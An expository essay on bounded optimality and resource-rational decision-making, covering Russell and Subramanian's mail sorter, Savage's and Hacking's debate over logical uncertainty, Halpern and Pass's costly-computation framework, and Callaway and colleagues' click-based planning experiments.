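The best list and the best single recogniser both scored highest with about six letters a minute, where the list scored about 7% higher without extra hardware. Choosing the recogniser that finished half the time worked as well as choosing the best single one when the average gap between letters was two seconds or less, but far worse when it was over five seconds. With a ten-second gap, this rule picks a recogniser that is right 99.99% of the time but often doesn't finish, although one that takes six seconds is nearly as accurate. Choosing the recogniser that finished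 90% of the time worked poorly when the gap was three seconds or less, but matched the best single recogniser once the gap exceeded four seconds.

The list was most useful when the gaps were unpredictable. In another test, the variance of the gaps was increased while their average stayed at 20 seconds. The list's score hardly changed, but the best single recogniser fell further behind. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 40 seconds, a six-second recogniser leaves 15% of letters without an answer. Starting the list with a one-second recogniser would reduce this to 2.5%.

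These results are better evidence for the method than for any particular sorter. The accuracy curve is an assumption, and Russell and Subramanian don't report how they weighted accuracy, rejections and speed, so 7% may be high or low for a real post office. The recognisers also can't use one another's results, though doing so would probably make a list more useful. The sorter runs the same list whether an address is neatly printed or scrawled.

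A designer also has to find out how good the recognisers are. Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on the loss from learning them from examples. If each learned recogniser is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of its quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q. The estimation error counts twice because she may overrate the list she installs and underrate a better one. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. They assume that she already knows the running times and the pattern of deadlines.

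### A program for deadlines nobody knows

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster processor can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

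V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is a version of M that runs k times as fast. In other words, in complex enough environments, the program's only serious fault is that it needs a faster machine. Computer scientists already judge ordinary algorithms this way when they ignore constant factors in running time. A constant k of 4 would be a modest concession, but the definition also allows a k of a billion.

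Under the looser standard, a designer can build a single program that works for every pattern of deadlines. The designer finds the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and has the machine run them in that order. With the three recognisers, the combined program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the quick recogniser for the 2-second deadline and again for the 4-second one, and then runs the slow recogniser.

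A machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted work. Suppose the ideal program for some deadline takes T seconds. The universal program contains a program at least as good, designed for a deadline of less than 2T. The programs that run before it take less than 2T in total, so the universal program finishes them and the good one in less than 4T, or less than T on the faster machine.

On that machine, the universal program has the slow recogniser's answer after 2.75 seconds. If deadlines are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, the program is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of this difference comes from the hardware, since a program designed for the fast machine and these deadlines would be worth about 0.58. The universal program is worth only 0.16 on the original machine. A designer who doesn't know the deadlines therefore loses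 little value if she can afford the faster machine, but more than a third of it if she can't.

The universal program still needs a stopping condition. With random deadlines, it stops when the next letter arrives. If delay instead lowers the value of a decision at a fixed rate, nothing interrupts the program, so the designer has to set the quality level at which it acts. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, Simon's term for the price at which his house-seller accepts an offer.

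### The designer's own computation

Bounded optimality accounts for all of the machine's computation but not for the designer's work in finding the program. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, objects that the burden has been "merely shifted to the designer". Finding the program that plays the best speed chess on a given computer can be as hard as finding the ideal strategy with no time limit. If the designer also has limited time, we can ask how she should use it, and the regress starts again outside the machine. She could include a penalty in the utility function for the computation each program uses when it runs, as in the bets on prime numbers in the next case, but that would still leave out the effort of searching for the program.

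This objection is weak for the mail sorter. The designer makes her 1.3 million comparisons once, and a machine that sorts six letters a minute handles 8,640 a day. After about five months, the search averages about one comparison per letter. Someone who needs a program for a single urgent decision can't spread the effort over many uses, and may do better with whatever program is available.

Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer. The agent is an algorithm running at some speed, and the notion of choice may not fit it naturally. The designer does choose, and we can use decision theory to judge her choice of algorithm. To judge how well she used her own time, we have to treat her as an agent too. This account fits the sorter well, since its code only runs down a list. It seems less convincing for a person, who can notice that she has spent too long on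 a question and stop, although Tash could reply that the person is relying on assumptions she isn't examining.

Psychologists face a similar objection. In *Humans*, Griffiths describes resource rationality, an approach he considers closely related to bounded optimality. It explains how people think by asking what makes the best use of a brain's limited resources. Something must have found those ways of thinking, and psychologists often say it was evolution. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) that this only moves the intractable problem from the brain to evolution. Evolution could have found good methods without finding the best ones, but then we can't assume that a method is optimal because people have it.

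One response is to count the time spent searching for a design as well. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to tools that design machine-learning programs automatically. Such a tool usually has to generate candidate programs and test each one on set-aside data within a time limit. One tool, auto-sklearn, starts with candidates that worked on earlier problems. Another, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools use their time in a provably optimal way. Somebody also has to design the tool, so Tash's question remains, though one tool can serve many problems.

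*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest extra input that would let an agent reach a required performance within a given amount of work, where work includes choosing which computations to run. This gives a rough measure of how much the designer has to tell the agent, but not of how hard that input was to find. For example, the prime factors of 82,717 take only a few digits to write down, but finding them takes computation.

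### Whether anyone can find the best program

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell says he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. This argument is correct, but it doesn't help anyone find that program. Russell and Subramanian joked in 1995 that they were not yet ready to announce the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Such a computer has 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

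According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), to guarantee that a search for a better program finishes, the designer must limit how long each candidate runs, how many candidates the search considers and how long each one takes to generate. The search then returns a new program only if that program scores higher than the old one in the time allowed. But if the limit on candidates is high enough to cover every program on the eight-megabyte computer, no real machine could complete the search, so the best chess program is computable but not feasible to find.

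Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve beyond simple agents. They expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs, and suggest starting with restricted machines and environments. In the mail sorter, for example, the program proved optimal is the best list of 40 given recognisers, but a cleverer program that isn't a list might beat it. The proof doesn't cover such programs, so its value depends on how many useful ones the designer left out.

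The best program also depends on the designer's assumptions about the machine and its environments. On a processor twice as fast, the slow recogniser would be worth about 0.46 and the middle one about 0.38, reversing their order. A mistake about the deadlines can do more damage. If letters arrive within 10 seconds, the middle recogniser alone and the quick one followed by the middle one are both worth 0.25. If letters arrive within 5 seconds, the middle recogniser alone never finishes in time and is worth nothing, while the two-step program is worth 0.12. A designer who maximised expected utility under the 10-second assumption would have had no reason to prefer the two-step program.

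If the designer gives some probability to faster mail, the safer program performs better, but she has to think of the possibility first. Russell and Subramanian hope that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs will stay much the same across a fairly wide range of machine speeds and environments, provided the machine is neither too small nor too powerful, though they present this as speculation.

Their proofs also assume that the pattern of mail stays the same and that learning happens before the program starts running. If the agent itself learns, its actions may change the problems it faces later. Russell and Subramanian add that an agent with too little memory may have no single program that stays best throughout its life. It would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program went out of date.

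## Betting on whether a number is prime

The designer of the mail sorter can't calculate when the next letter will arrive. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi could calculate the digit, but observing the world wouldn't help her find it, except perhaps by showing her somebody else's calculation. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1967) used this bet to show a difficulty in the theory he had helped to build.

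On that theory, a rational person's probabilities must be consistent with logic and arithmetic. The quadrillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so she should give the true digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. If someone offers her $10 for naming it, she should name it at once, because she is already certain and would gain nothing by calculating.

A real person would have to guess the digit, which is worth $1 on average. Calculating it would raise this to $10, so calculating is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9. Savage saw that someone who complied fully with the theory would have to calculate the digit even when this cost more than the prize. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes him calling some departures from the theory "even laudable".

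### Calculation as a way of finding out

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in 1967 with *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (republished online in 2012). He dropped the requirement that a rational person be certain of every logical truth. A digit remains possible for her until she knows it is wrong, so she can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. Calculating then gives her new information, much as an experiment would, and she can compare its value with the effort of getting it.

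In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) develops this comparison into an account of metareasoning and discusses Hacking's example of a data scientist who runs simulations. She can learn about a mathematical quantity from a simulation just as she can learn about an election from a poll, even though its value already follows from things she accepts.

Hacking's reply may seem too lenient, because if people needn't believe anything they haven't worked out, someone who never works anything out can hardly be wrong. It helps to consider how much effort a calculation takes. We can then criticise a person for losing $1,000 on a sum she could have done in a minute, without also criticising her for not knowing the quadrillionth digit of pi.

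It is harder to say in general what a person has available without further thought. Schwarz observes that standard Bayesian models, which represent beliefs as probabilities, treat everything an agent believes as instantly accessible. He would like a model that drops this assumption without describing how the agent's mind works, but he isn't sure one exists.

### Choosing a machine

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe the machinery explicitly. Their agent chooses a Turing machine, an idealised computer running a particular program, and the machine's output becomes the agent's act. Each machine also has a complexity on each input. This can be its running time, the memory it uses, the size of its program, or even how hard the program is to think of. The expected utility of choosing machine M is

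EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

where t is the input, s is the state of the world, O is the machine's output and C is its complexity. Utility therefore depends on how the agent reached the answer as well as on the answer.

The states have to include impossible ones. Many people are unsure whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so no consistent description of the world makes it prime, but Halpern and Pass allow a state in which it is. They also allow states in which a program takes more or fewer steps than it really does.

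Without these states, Savage's difficulty would return. For every number, some machine gives the right answer in a single step, because one machine always prints "prime" and another always prints "composite". An agent who knew all of arithmetic would pick the correct one. Halpern and Pass's agent has to choose her machine either before she sees the number, or after she sees it but without knowing which of the two is right.

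In their main example, the agent is given a number and can say "prime", say "composite" or decline to answer. They give three versions of the payoffs. The first, in dollars, comes from the paper's introduction. The second comes from its formal model, which doesn't specify the payoff for a wrong answer, so the −10 here is an assumption. The third comes from Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*.

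| Right answer | Wrong answer | Declining | Confidence needed to answer | Gain from a sure answer over declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 1 | 50.05% | 999 |
| 10 | −10 | 1 | 55% | 9 |
| 2 | −1,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 1 |

With the second set of payoffs, running a machine that is certain to be right beats declining only if the machine costs less than 9. In the formal model, a machine costs nothing if it finishes within 2^20 (about a million) steps and 10 if it doesn't. A right answer that comes too late is therefore worth 0, which is less than the agent would get by declining.

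### Why factoring is a better example

Comparing computation only with declining can be misleading, because the agent can also guess. The numbers in the formal model are all below 2^40, and only about 3.7% of those are prime. If the number is picked at random, always saying "composite" earns about 9.25 on average, so computing the answer is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.75, not 9. Halpern and Pass point out that this guess does well on random numbers. The limit is 9 if whoever sets the bet makes prime and composite equally likely, since guessing then earns 0 on average and the agent's best alternative is to decline.

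The third set of payoffs discourages guessing with a large penalty for wrong answers. About 2.9% of odd numbers just above 2^100 are prime, so saying "composite" would lose about 27 on average. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline as the numbers get longer and take more computation to test. But primes also become rarer. Beyond about 870 digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so an agent that does no computing should say "composite" instead of declining.

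Primality is also quick to test. For any number below 2^40, five rounds of a standard test show with certainty whether it is prime, using a few hundred multiplications. Fast methods exist for much longer numbers too. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and suppose that the agent has no computer.

Factoring illustrates the point without that assumption. Suppose someone shows you the product of two secret 150-digit primes and offers you 10 for finding them, or 1 for declining. Guessing would almost certainly fail, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, though anyone could check them with a single multiplication. Taking the 1 seems reasonable, whatever the standard theory implies.

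### What an algorithm is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it raises the expected utility of the agent's best choice. Halpern and Pass extend this to information about machines. If q is what the agent might learn, the value of computational information is

E[max EU(M | q)] − max EU(M)

where each maximum is over the machines she can choose. (They use a supremum, which also covers cases where there is no single best machine.) In the first term she picks a machine after learning q, and in the second she picks one without it.

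The payoffs are 10 for a correct answer, −10 for a wrong one and 1 for declining the bet. If prime and composite are equally likely, an agent who knows no useful method will decline. Learning of a program that is always right and finishes in time raises her expected utility from 1 to 10, so the information is worth 9. If the number is instead chosen at random, she can already expect 9.25 by guessing "composite", so the same information is worth only 0.75.

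She might instead have a program she doesn't fully trust. Suppose that prime and composite are again equally likely, the program costs nothing to run, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is always right and a 40% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. Using it is worth 6. If she could find out which kind of program it is, she would use a good one and decline the bet with a bad one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. Finding out is therefore worth 0.4. If she thought the program had only a 10% chance of being good, finding out would be worth 0.9, because using the program without checking it would be worth only 1, the same as declining.

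Halpern and Pass also describe a safe that contains a secret worth $1 million. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2^20 of the 2^40 possibilities. Her chance of opening the safe is therefore about one in a million, which is worth about 95 cents. If she learns the first 20 digits, she can try every remaining combination and is sure to open it. Halpern and Pass say a standard calculation would give these digits no value, because she learns nothing about the secret from them.

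This seems to depend on how we list her options. If the options are sequences of combinations to try, a standard calculation gives the digits a value of almost $1 million. Not knowing a combination is ordinary ignorance about the world, and the problem is unusual only because of the time limit. Learning that a program is always right is a better example, since that already follows from the program and the rules of arithmetic.

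A conversation can be valuable in the same way. Suppose an agent wins 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. A blind guess is worth 1 on average, but with seven yes-or-no questions she can halve the possibilities each time and be certain to win, so the conversation is worth 99. Halpern and Pass then imagine an informant who will reveal the number only if she factors the product of two large primes. This conversation is also worth 99 if we ignore computation, but almost nothing if we count it and factoring is hard.

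### Stopping early and sticking with what you have

Halpern and Pass use the same framework to explain some well-known biases, such as people's tendency to give too much weight to the first evidence they receive. In the model, an agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. She can read a series of signals, each of which is right with the same probability. She gets 1 for a correct guess, minus a small amount for each signal she reads. After enough signals, the expected gain from reading another is smaller than that amount, so she ignores the rest.

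Suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time and that reading one reduces her payoff by 0.04. Her best policy is to stop as soon as one answer leads by two. If the signals are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, she reads the first two and guesses 1, although four of the six signals are 0. Someone who could read all six without reducing their payoff would guess 0.

Belief polarisation, in which two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, works similarly. Suppose Ann starts out leaning toward 1 by the equivalent of one signal, and Ben leans toward 0 by the same amount. The signals are 1, 0, 0, 0. Ann reads the first signal, which gives 1 a lead of two, and settles on 1. Ben is undecided after the first signal, reads two more and settles on 0. If Ann had read all four signals, she would have favoured 0 as well.

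The model explains why someone might stop paying attention, but not why someone who reads all the evidence would still give the later parts too little weight, or take them to support what she already believes.

Halpern and Pass illustrate the status quo bias with a finding by the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than new arrivals did. Suppose your present plan is worth 10, a new one is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14, and the effort of working out which reduces your payoff by 3. Looking would let you gain 4 half the time, an average gain of only 2, so it is better not to look. A new colleague with no plan has to examine something anyway. If the effort of getting started grows with the number of plans, adding options can make people even more likely to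 keep the plan they have.

This explanation assumes that older and newer professors value the plans in essentially the same way. Older professors who wanted to keep their doctors might make the same choices even if comparing plans took no effort.

### Charging for computation or limiting it

In these examples the agent may use as much computation as she likes, but using more lowers her payoff. The economist Ariel Rubinstein took this approach to games in 1986. His players choose a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as signals arrive, and they are penalized more for machines with more states. A year earlier, Abraham Neyman had limited the number of states without penalizing players for using them. The mail sorter has a limit like Neyman's, since its designer must pick a program that the machine can run.

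In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) show that limited memory can also produce polarisation. They describe work by the economist Andrea Wilson on an agent who receives signals about whether the world is good or bad and must eventually act on them. An agent with unlimited memory would count every signal. If the agent is an automaton with only a few states and receives many signals before deciding, the best strategy is to ignore all but the strongest signal for each side. The automaton's states form a line from "good" to "bad", and it rarely leaves either end once it gets there.

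Suppose two such automata each have five states, numbered from 0 ("good") to 4 ("bad"), and start in states 1 and 2. Early signals favour "good" and move each automaton down one state. Later signals favour "bad" and move the second automaton up to state 4, while the first is stuck in state 0.

An automaton can also do well with very little memory. Halpern and colleagues tested a family of simple automata in a world that switches between good and bad with a probability of 0.001 per round. A risky act gains 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, while a safe act gains nothing and gives no signal. An agent who always knew the state could average at most 0.5 per round. In one set of tests, a five-state automaton averaged more than 0.4, and a two-state one averaged more than 0.15.

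Halpern and colleagues note that a large enough charge for extra states can stand in for a limit on them. But a charge and a limit behave differently when the stakes change. In the prime-number bet, using a machine that runs past 2^20 steps subtracts 10 from the payoff, so nobody would use one to win 10. If the prize for a right answer rose to 1,000, the agent would net 990 and should run the machine. Under a strict limit of 2^20 steps, the agent couldn't run it for any prize.

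### Games without an equilibrium

Reducing players' payoffs for the computation they use can also remove a game's usual solution, a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move at random with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass consider a version that deducts 2 from a player's payoff for using a program that randomises and 1 for using one that always makes the same move.

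Against any opponent, at least one fixed move does as well on average as playing at random, and it takes less computation. So neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to a different move, so there is no equilibrium.

The same thing can happen when the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can't give three moves exactly equal chances, because no power of 2 is divisible by 3. But it can come extremely close, so the players can still reach a point where neither would gain much by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass also show that an equilibrium exists when randomising carries no penalty and there are finitely many possible inputs and basic machines.

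### Where the costs come from

An obvious objection to this framework is that it can explain anything. If someone behaves strangely, we can always say that behaving differently would have taken too much effort. Halpern and Pass concede that, for any strategy a machine can carry out, they can set the penalties for effort so that it is the best one. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know aren't the best because switching takes effort. This is true, but we can't tell from it which explanations of this kind to believe.

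A better reply is that we can derive predictions by assuming a particular computational cost. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate each get 3 per round, and one who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If the number of rounds is fixed and computation has no cost, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. But people often cooperate, for example by playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against tit for tat, a player gains by defecting only in the last round, where the gain is 2, and has to keep count to know when that is. If each round is worth 90% as much as the one before, defecting in round 20 gains only about 0.24. A player who would lose more than that by keeping count should cooperate to the end.

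Halpern and Pass suggest testing this by showing the players how many rounds remain. If people then defect more near the end, that supports the idea that keeping count has a computational cost. If nothing changes, they are probably cooperating for another reason.

The guessing game with signals allows a similar test. If each signal costs 0.04, the agent should stop at a lead of two when a correct guess is worth 1, and at a lead of five when it is worth 10. Someone who stops at two in both cases doesn't have a fixed cost of 0.04 per signal, and we shouldn't make the theory fit by assuming a different cost for each prize.

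The agent also needs to know the costs. In their 2014 paper, Halpern and Pass mostly assume that she does, and they don't count the cost of working out which machine is best. They think this suits people with enough experience of the machines. Their 2011 paper allows her to be uncertain about running times. Suppose a program is always right but has only a 2/3 chance of finishing within the free 2^20 steps. If it finishes late, its answer is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so running it is worth about 6.67 on average. Adding a timer that makes it decline just before the limit raises this to 7.

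But she still has to estimate the probability of 2/3. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that this can take computation too, which brings back the regress of deciding how to decide. They suggest letting the machines compute the probabilities and utilities as well, perhaps starting from a range of estimates and narrowing it over time. Someone who has timed the program on a hundred similar numbers can use the share that finished. For an unfamiliar problem she may have to guess, and their framework takes that guess as given.

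## How people plan when each look costs something

In Halpern and Pass's framework, the theorist sets the cost of each computation. Researchers studying real people can't observe what a thought costs, or even which thoughts a person has had. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues dealt with this by moving part of the planning onto a screen and charging participants for it.

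Participants planned a three-step route through a branching map. Each of the three possible first moves led to a single second location, where the path split in two, so there were twelve locations and six routes. Every location had a payoff of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely, which stayed hidden until a participant clicked on the location. Each click cost 1 point. Participants could click as often as they liked before choosing a route and collecting the payoffs along it. Each click stands for a step of thought, such as imagining one stop on a road trip and reassessing every trip that includes it.

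### The best clicking policy

Deciding what to click is a metalevel Markov decision process, like choosing which simulation to run in a board game. The state is what the screen shows. Each of the 12 locations is either hidden or shows one of four payoffs, so there are 5^12, or about 244 million, possible states.

Callaway and colleagues found the best policy by backward induction, which starts at the end, when every payoff is visible and the planner can only take the best route. When one payoff is hidden, she compares the expected score from taking the best-looking route now with the expected score after one more click, minus the 1 point deducted for clicking. The resulting values allow the same comparison for screens with two hidden payoffs, and so on back to the blank map.

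On a blank map, every route is worth 0 on average. Suppose the planner clicks on one of the first locations. If it shows 10 or 5, she goes that way. Otherwise she takes another route, which is still worth 0 on average. The click therefore gains her an average of (10 + 5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3.75 points, much more than its fee.

Now suppose it showed 10. The best policy is then to skip the next location along and look at one of the two end locations. Looking at the next location gains nothing by itself, because even if it showed −10, the branch would still be worth 0, no less than the others, so she would have no reason to change her route. Looking at an end location gains 3.75, because she can take the other end if that one is bad.

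In simulations, the best policy always revealed a payoff on the most promising route that still had hidden ones. It stopped when further clicks were no longer worth their fees. Early on, it stopped only if it had found a very good route. After many clicks, few of the remaining payoffs could change the choice, so it accepted a less promising route, much as Simon's fully rational house-seller lowers his price as the days run out.

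### What people clicked

Callaway and colleagues excluded nine people who had ignored instructions or misunderstood the task. The remaining 51 participants each solved 30 maps and averaged 6.54 points per map, compared with 9.33 for the best policy. They took the best route given what they had uncovered 98.6% of the time, so nearly all the lost points were due to how they clicked.

The researchers compared the best policy with several rivals. Depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another, while breadth-first search checks all the first steps, then all the second ones. Best-first search explores whichever route seems best so far. Progressive deepening resembles depth-first search but goes back to the start after each route. These four could also satisfice and ignore routes that looked bad. A fifth rival, directed cognition, evaluates each run of clicks along a route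 as if it were the last.

| Model | BIC (lower is better) | Improvement on random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 30,625 | 11.5% |
| Best-first | 31,744 | 8.3% |
| Breadth-first | 32,387 | 6.4% |
| Depth-first | 32,454 | 6.2% |
| Progressive deepening | 32,476 | 6.2% |
| Directed cognition | 34,025 | 1.7% |
| Random | 34,579 | 0% |

The BIC measures how well a model predicts the clicks, with a penalty for each adjustable number in it. The best policy ranked first, but its 11.5% improvement is small, partly because many clicks are interchangeable, and no model can predict which of three identical branches someone will try first. People also often departed from the policy. About 45% of their decisions to click or stop were not the best available, but most of these mistakes were small, and their decisions overall still achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value of computation. Of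 the mistakes, 28.3% were stopping too early, 6.3% were stopping too late, and the rest were clicking on the wrong location.

Participants also tended to look at locations in the order they would visit them. They preferred the first step to the second by 72.6% to 10%, although the two are equally good under the best policy. After finding a large payoff at the first step, they looked at the next location 51.5% of the time and skipped to an end 28.9% of the time. The sum above shows that the next location is not worth looking at by itself.

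In a second experiment, Callaway and colleagues made the payoffs vary much more at either the start or the end of the map. The largest were ±4 at the first step, ±8 at the second and ±48 at the third, or the reverse. When the large payoffs were at the end, 95% of first clicks were on an end location, compared with 0.3% when they were at the start. People who found a 48 at the end stopped looking 81.6% of the time, as the best policy would. None of the classic search rules produces this backward planning, though directed cognition does.

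### Waiting instead of paying

The same researchers later ran four larger experiments in which each click brought a three-second wait instead of a fee. They compared the best policy with 48 other models, each combining one of three search orders with any combination of four limits on the search. The limits were stopping at a route that was good enough, stopping when one route was far enough ahead, dropping poor routes, and looking only a few steps ahead. They fitted each model to a person's behavior on some maps and tested it on that person's other maps, so a model wouldn't score better just because it had more adjustable parameters.

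In the first of these experiments, with 95 participants, the best policy predicted clicks better overall than any other model. When the models were compared for each person separately, the best policy fitted 45 people most closely, some form of best-first search fitted 41, and other models fitted the remaining nine. Best-first search earns almost as many points as the best policy on these maps, so the two are hard to tell apart. Participants earned 0.92 points less per map than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random.

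The second experiment distinguished between the models better. Its 298 participants chose among four routes of five steps, and the location of the extreme payoffs varied. The best policy resembles breadth-first search when the extreme payoffs are at the start of each route, depth-first search when they are at the end, and best-first search when they can be anywhere. People's clicks followed the same pattern, so no single search rule could describe them all. But when extreme payoffs could be anywhere, a best-first search that stopped once one route was far enough ahead predicted the clicks better than the best policy did.

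When 291 people could click anywhere, those who knew that the large payoffs were at the end usually looked there first. When payoffs were the same size everywhere, people mostly worked forward. In 92.4% of clicks, they had already seen the location that came before the one they chose, compared with 75.5% for the best policy. This habit hardly lowered the payoff they could have earned.

The habit of looking forward appeared again when 93 people acted as travel agents and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They broke the habit in 7.2% of their searches, more often when they had more to gain by doing so. In this experiment, the optimal policy made the best predictions only after the researchers added a preference for looking forward. Without that preference, breadth-first search predicted better.

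Across all four experiments, the best policy predicted clicks better than the alternatives in seven of eight environments. A myopic policy generally did badly at both earning points and predicting what people did.

### How many decision systems to have

An agent could also save effort by choosing among a few ready-made ways of thinking instead of weighing each step. Psychologists often describe people as having two, a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) asked how many systems an agent should have when choosing among them also takes effort. For both a single choice between two options and planning a series of actions with uncertain results, the answer depended on how much the environment varied and how much effort it took to choose a system. When two systems were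 best, the pair combined a fast, error-prone system with a slow, accurate one.

For example, suppose a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0. An agent faces easy, medium and hard problems equally often, and could have any of three systems. The table lists the average value of each system's answers, minus the effort of running it.

| Problem | Fast system | Medium system | Slow system |
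|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Middling | 7 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Hard | 5 | 5 | 8 |

An agent with only one system should have the slow one, which earns 8. If it always picks the best system for each problem, it can earn 8.5 with the fast and slow systems and 8.67 with all three. But having more systems to choose from may lower its payoff. If each extra system lowers it by 0.1, the agent should have all three. If the reduction is 0.3, it should have two, and if it is 0.6, only the slow one. An agent that meets only hard problems needs only the slow system, even if extra systems don't lower its payoff.

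In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) find a plausible range of conditions in which an agent does best with two systems, one that deliberates and one that doesn't deliberate at all. This helps explain why people might have two systems, but it is weak evidence that they do. If psychologists concluded that people had one system or five, someone could probably find a cost of choosing between systems that made that number best.

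### Choosing a procedure or learning one

The click experiments are good evidence that people adapt their planning to the problem, but much weaker evidence that they do this by choosing among decision procedures. Each participant faced only one arrangement of payoffs, after reading about it and practising, so nobody had to switch between ways of planning.

The best policy gives a value to each possible click rather than containing a list of procedures, and "depth-first" is our name for the resulting pattern of clicks. At the level of the agent, we can say that someone decided to plan backward because the large payoffs were at the end, though the process in her brain may only have learned to look where large payoffs usually are.

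*Learning to select computations* shows that learning of this kind can work well. Its program estimates the value of another computation instead of calculating it in full. It uses two easier quantities, the gain if this computation were the last and the gain from perfect information, since the true gain should lie between them. It learns by trial and error how much weight to give each of these and the cost. In one test, the program had to predict a yes-or-no outcome and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence. The learned rule scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy, and on average 20.3% above the myopic one. This shows that an agent can think selectively without comparing procedures each time it decides, though it doesn't show that people learn the same way.

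Participants in the click experiments were told the odds, but people often have to plan without knowing them. Godara, Aléman and Yu (2024), in *Metareasoning in uncertain environments*, extend the theory to this case, using slot machines with unknown payout rates. Their agent can play a machine, or first extend its plan by considering one more play and its possible results. It assumes that after the last play in its plan, it will stick with whichever machine then looks best.

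Suppose machine A has paid out 1 point on two of its three plays, which puts its estimated rate at 3/5. Machine B is untried, with an estimated rate of 1/2, and ten plays remain. Without planning, the agent plays A and expects 6 points. If it considers trying B, it sees that a win would raise B's rate to 2/3, while after a loss it could return to A. Trying B is therefore worth

0.5 + 9 × (½ × 2/3 + ½ × 3/5) = 6.2

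The agent estimates that this step of planning gains 0.2 points. If planning costs more than that, the agent should stay with A. With only three plays left, trying B is worth about 1.77 points and staying with A is worth 1.8, so planning would not change its choice.

Godara and colleagues prove that the best planner thinks only when doing so will change its next move, since any other thinking can wait. A person could follow this rule exactly only if she already knew where her thinking would lead. People seem more likely to follow a looser version, exploring unfamiliar options less when thinking is harder. Godara and colleagues say their model matches the general pattern of earlier findings about people under mental load, but their work is theoretical and its new predictions still need testing.

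### Can the theory fail?

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, recommend resource rationality for studying thought in general. They argue that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so researchers need strong assumptions to narrow them down.

Critics reply that a researcher can keep adjusting the supposed limits on people's resources until almost any behaviour looks rational. Halpern and Pass faced the same objection, and it is partly justified for the experiments with a three-second wait, where the researchers fitted a cost per click to each person. Some fitting is reasonable, because three seconds may bother one person more than another, but someone who stopped early out of carelessness would appear to have a high cost. Similarly, the researchers suggest that people prefer looking forward because thinking out of order takes extra effort. This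 is plausible, but they inferred the extra effort from the preference it is supposed to explain.

The theory is still testable even though the cost is fitted, because a single number has to predict both where a person looks and when she stops, on maps that weren't used to fit it. The theory also predicted that people who clicked less would keep more closely to the most promising route, and they did. The competing heuristic models had three to nine adjustable numbers but usually predicted worse.

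If the experimenter sets the fee, researchers can better test whether people plan as well as the fee allows. When each click takes exactly 1 point, they can calculate the best possible score without fitting anything to the participants. People fell about 30% short of that score, so they did not plan as well as the fee allowed.

Someone could still defend it by saying that each click also took effort worth half a point, which would explain why people stopped too early. Callaway and colleagues suggest a related explanation, since their model assumes that working out the best click takes no effort. An experiment could vary the fee to test whether the same half point still explains when people stop, much as varying the prize would test a fixed cost per signal in the guessing game.

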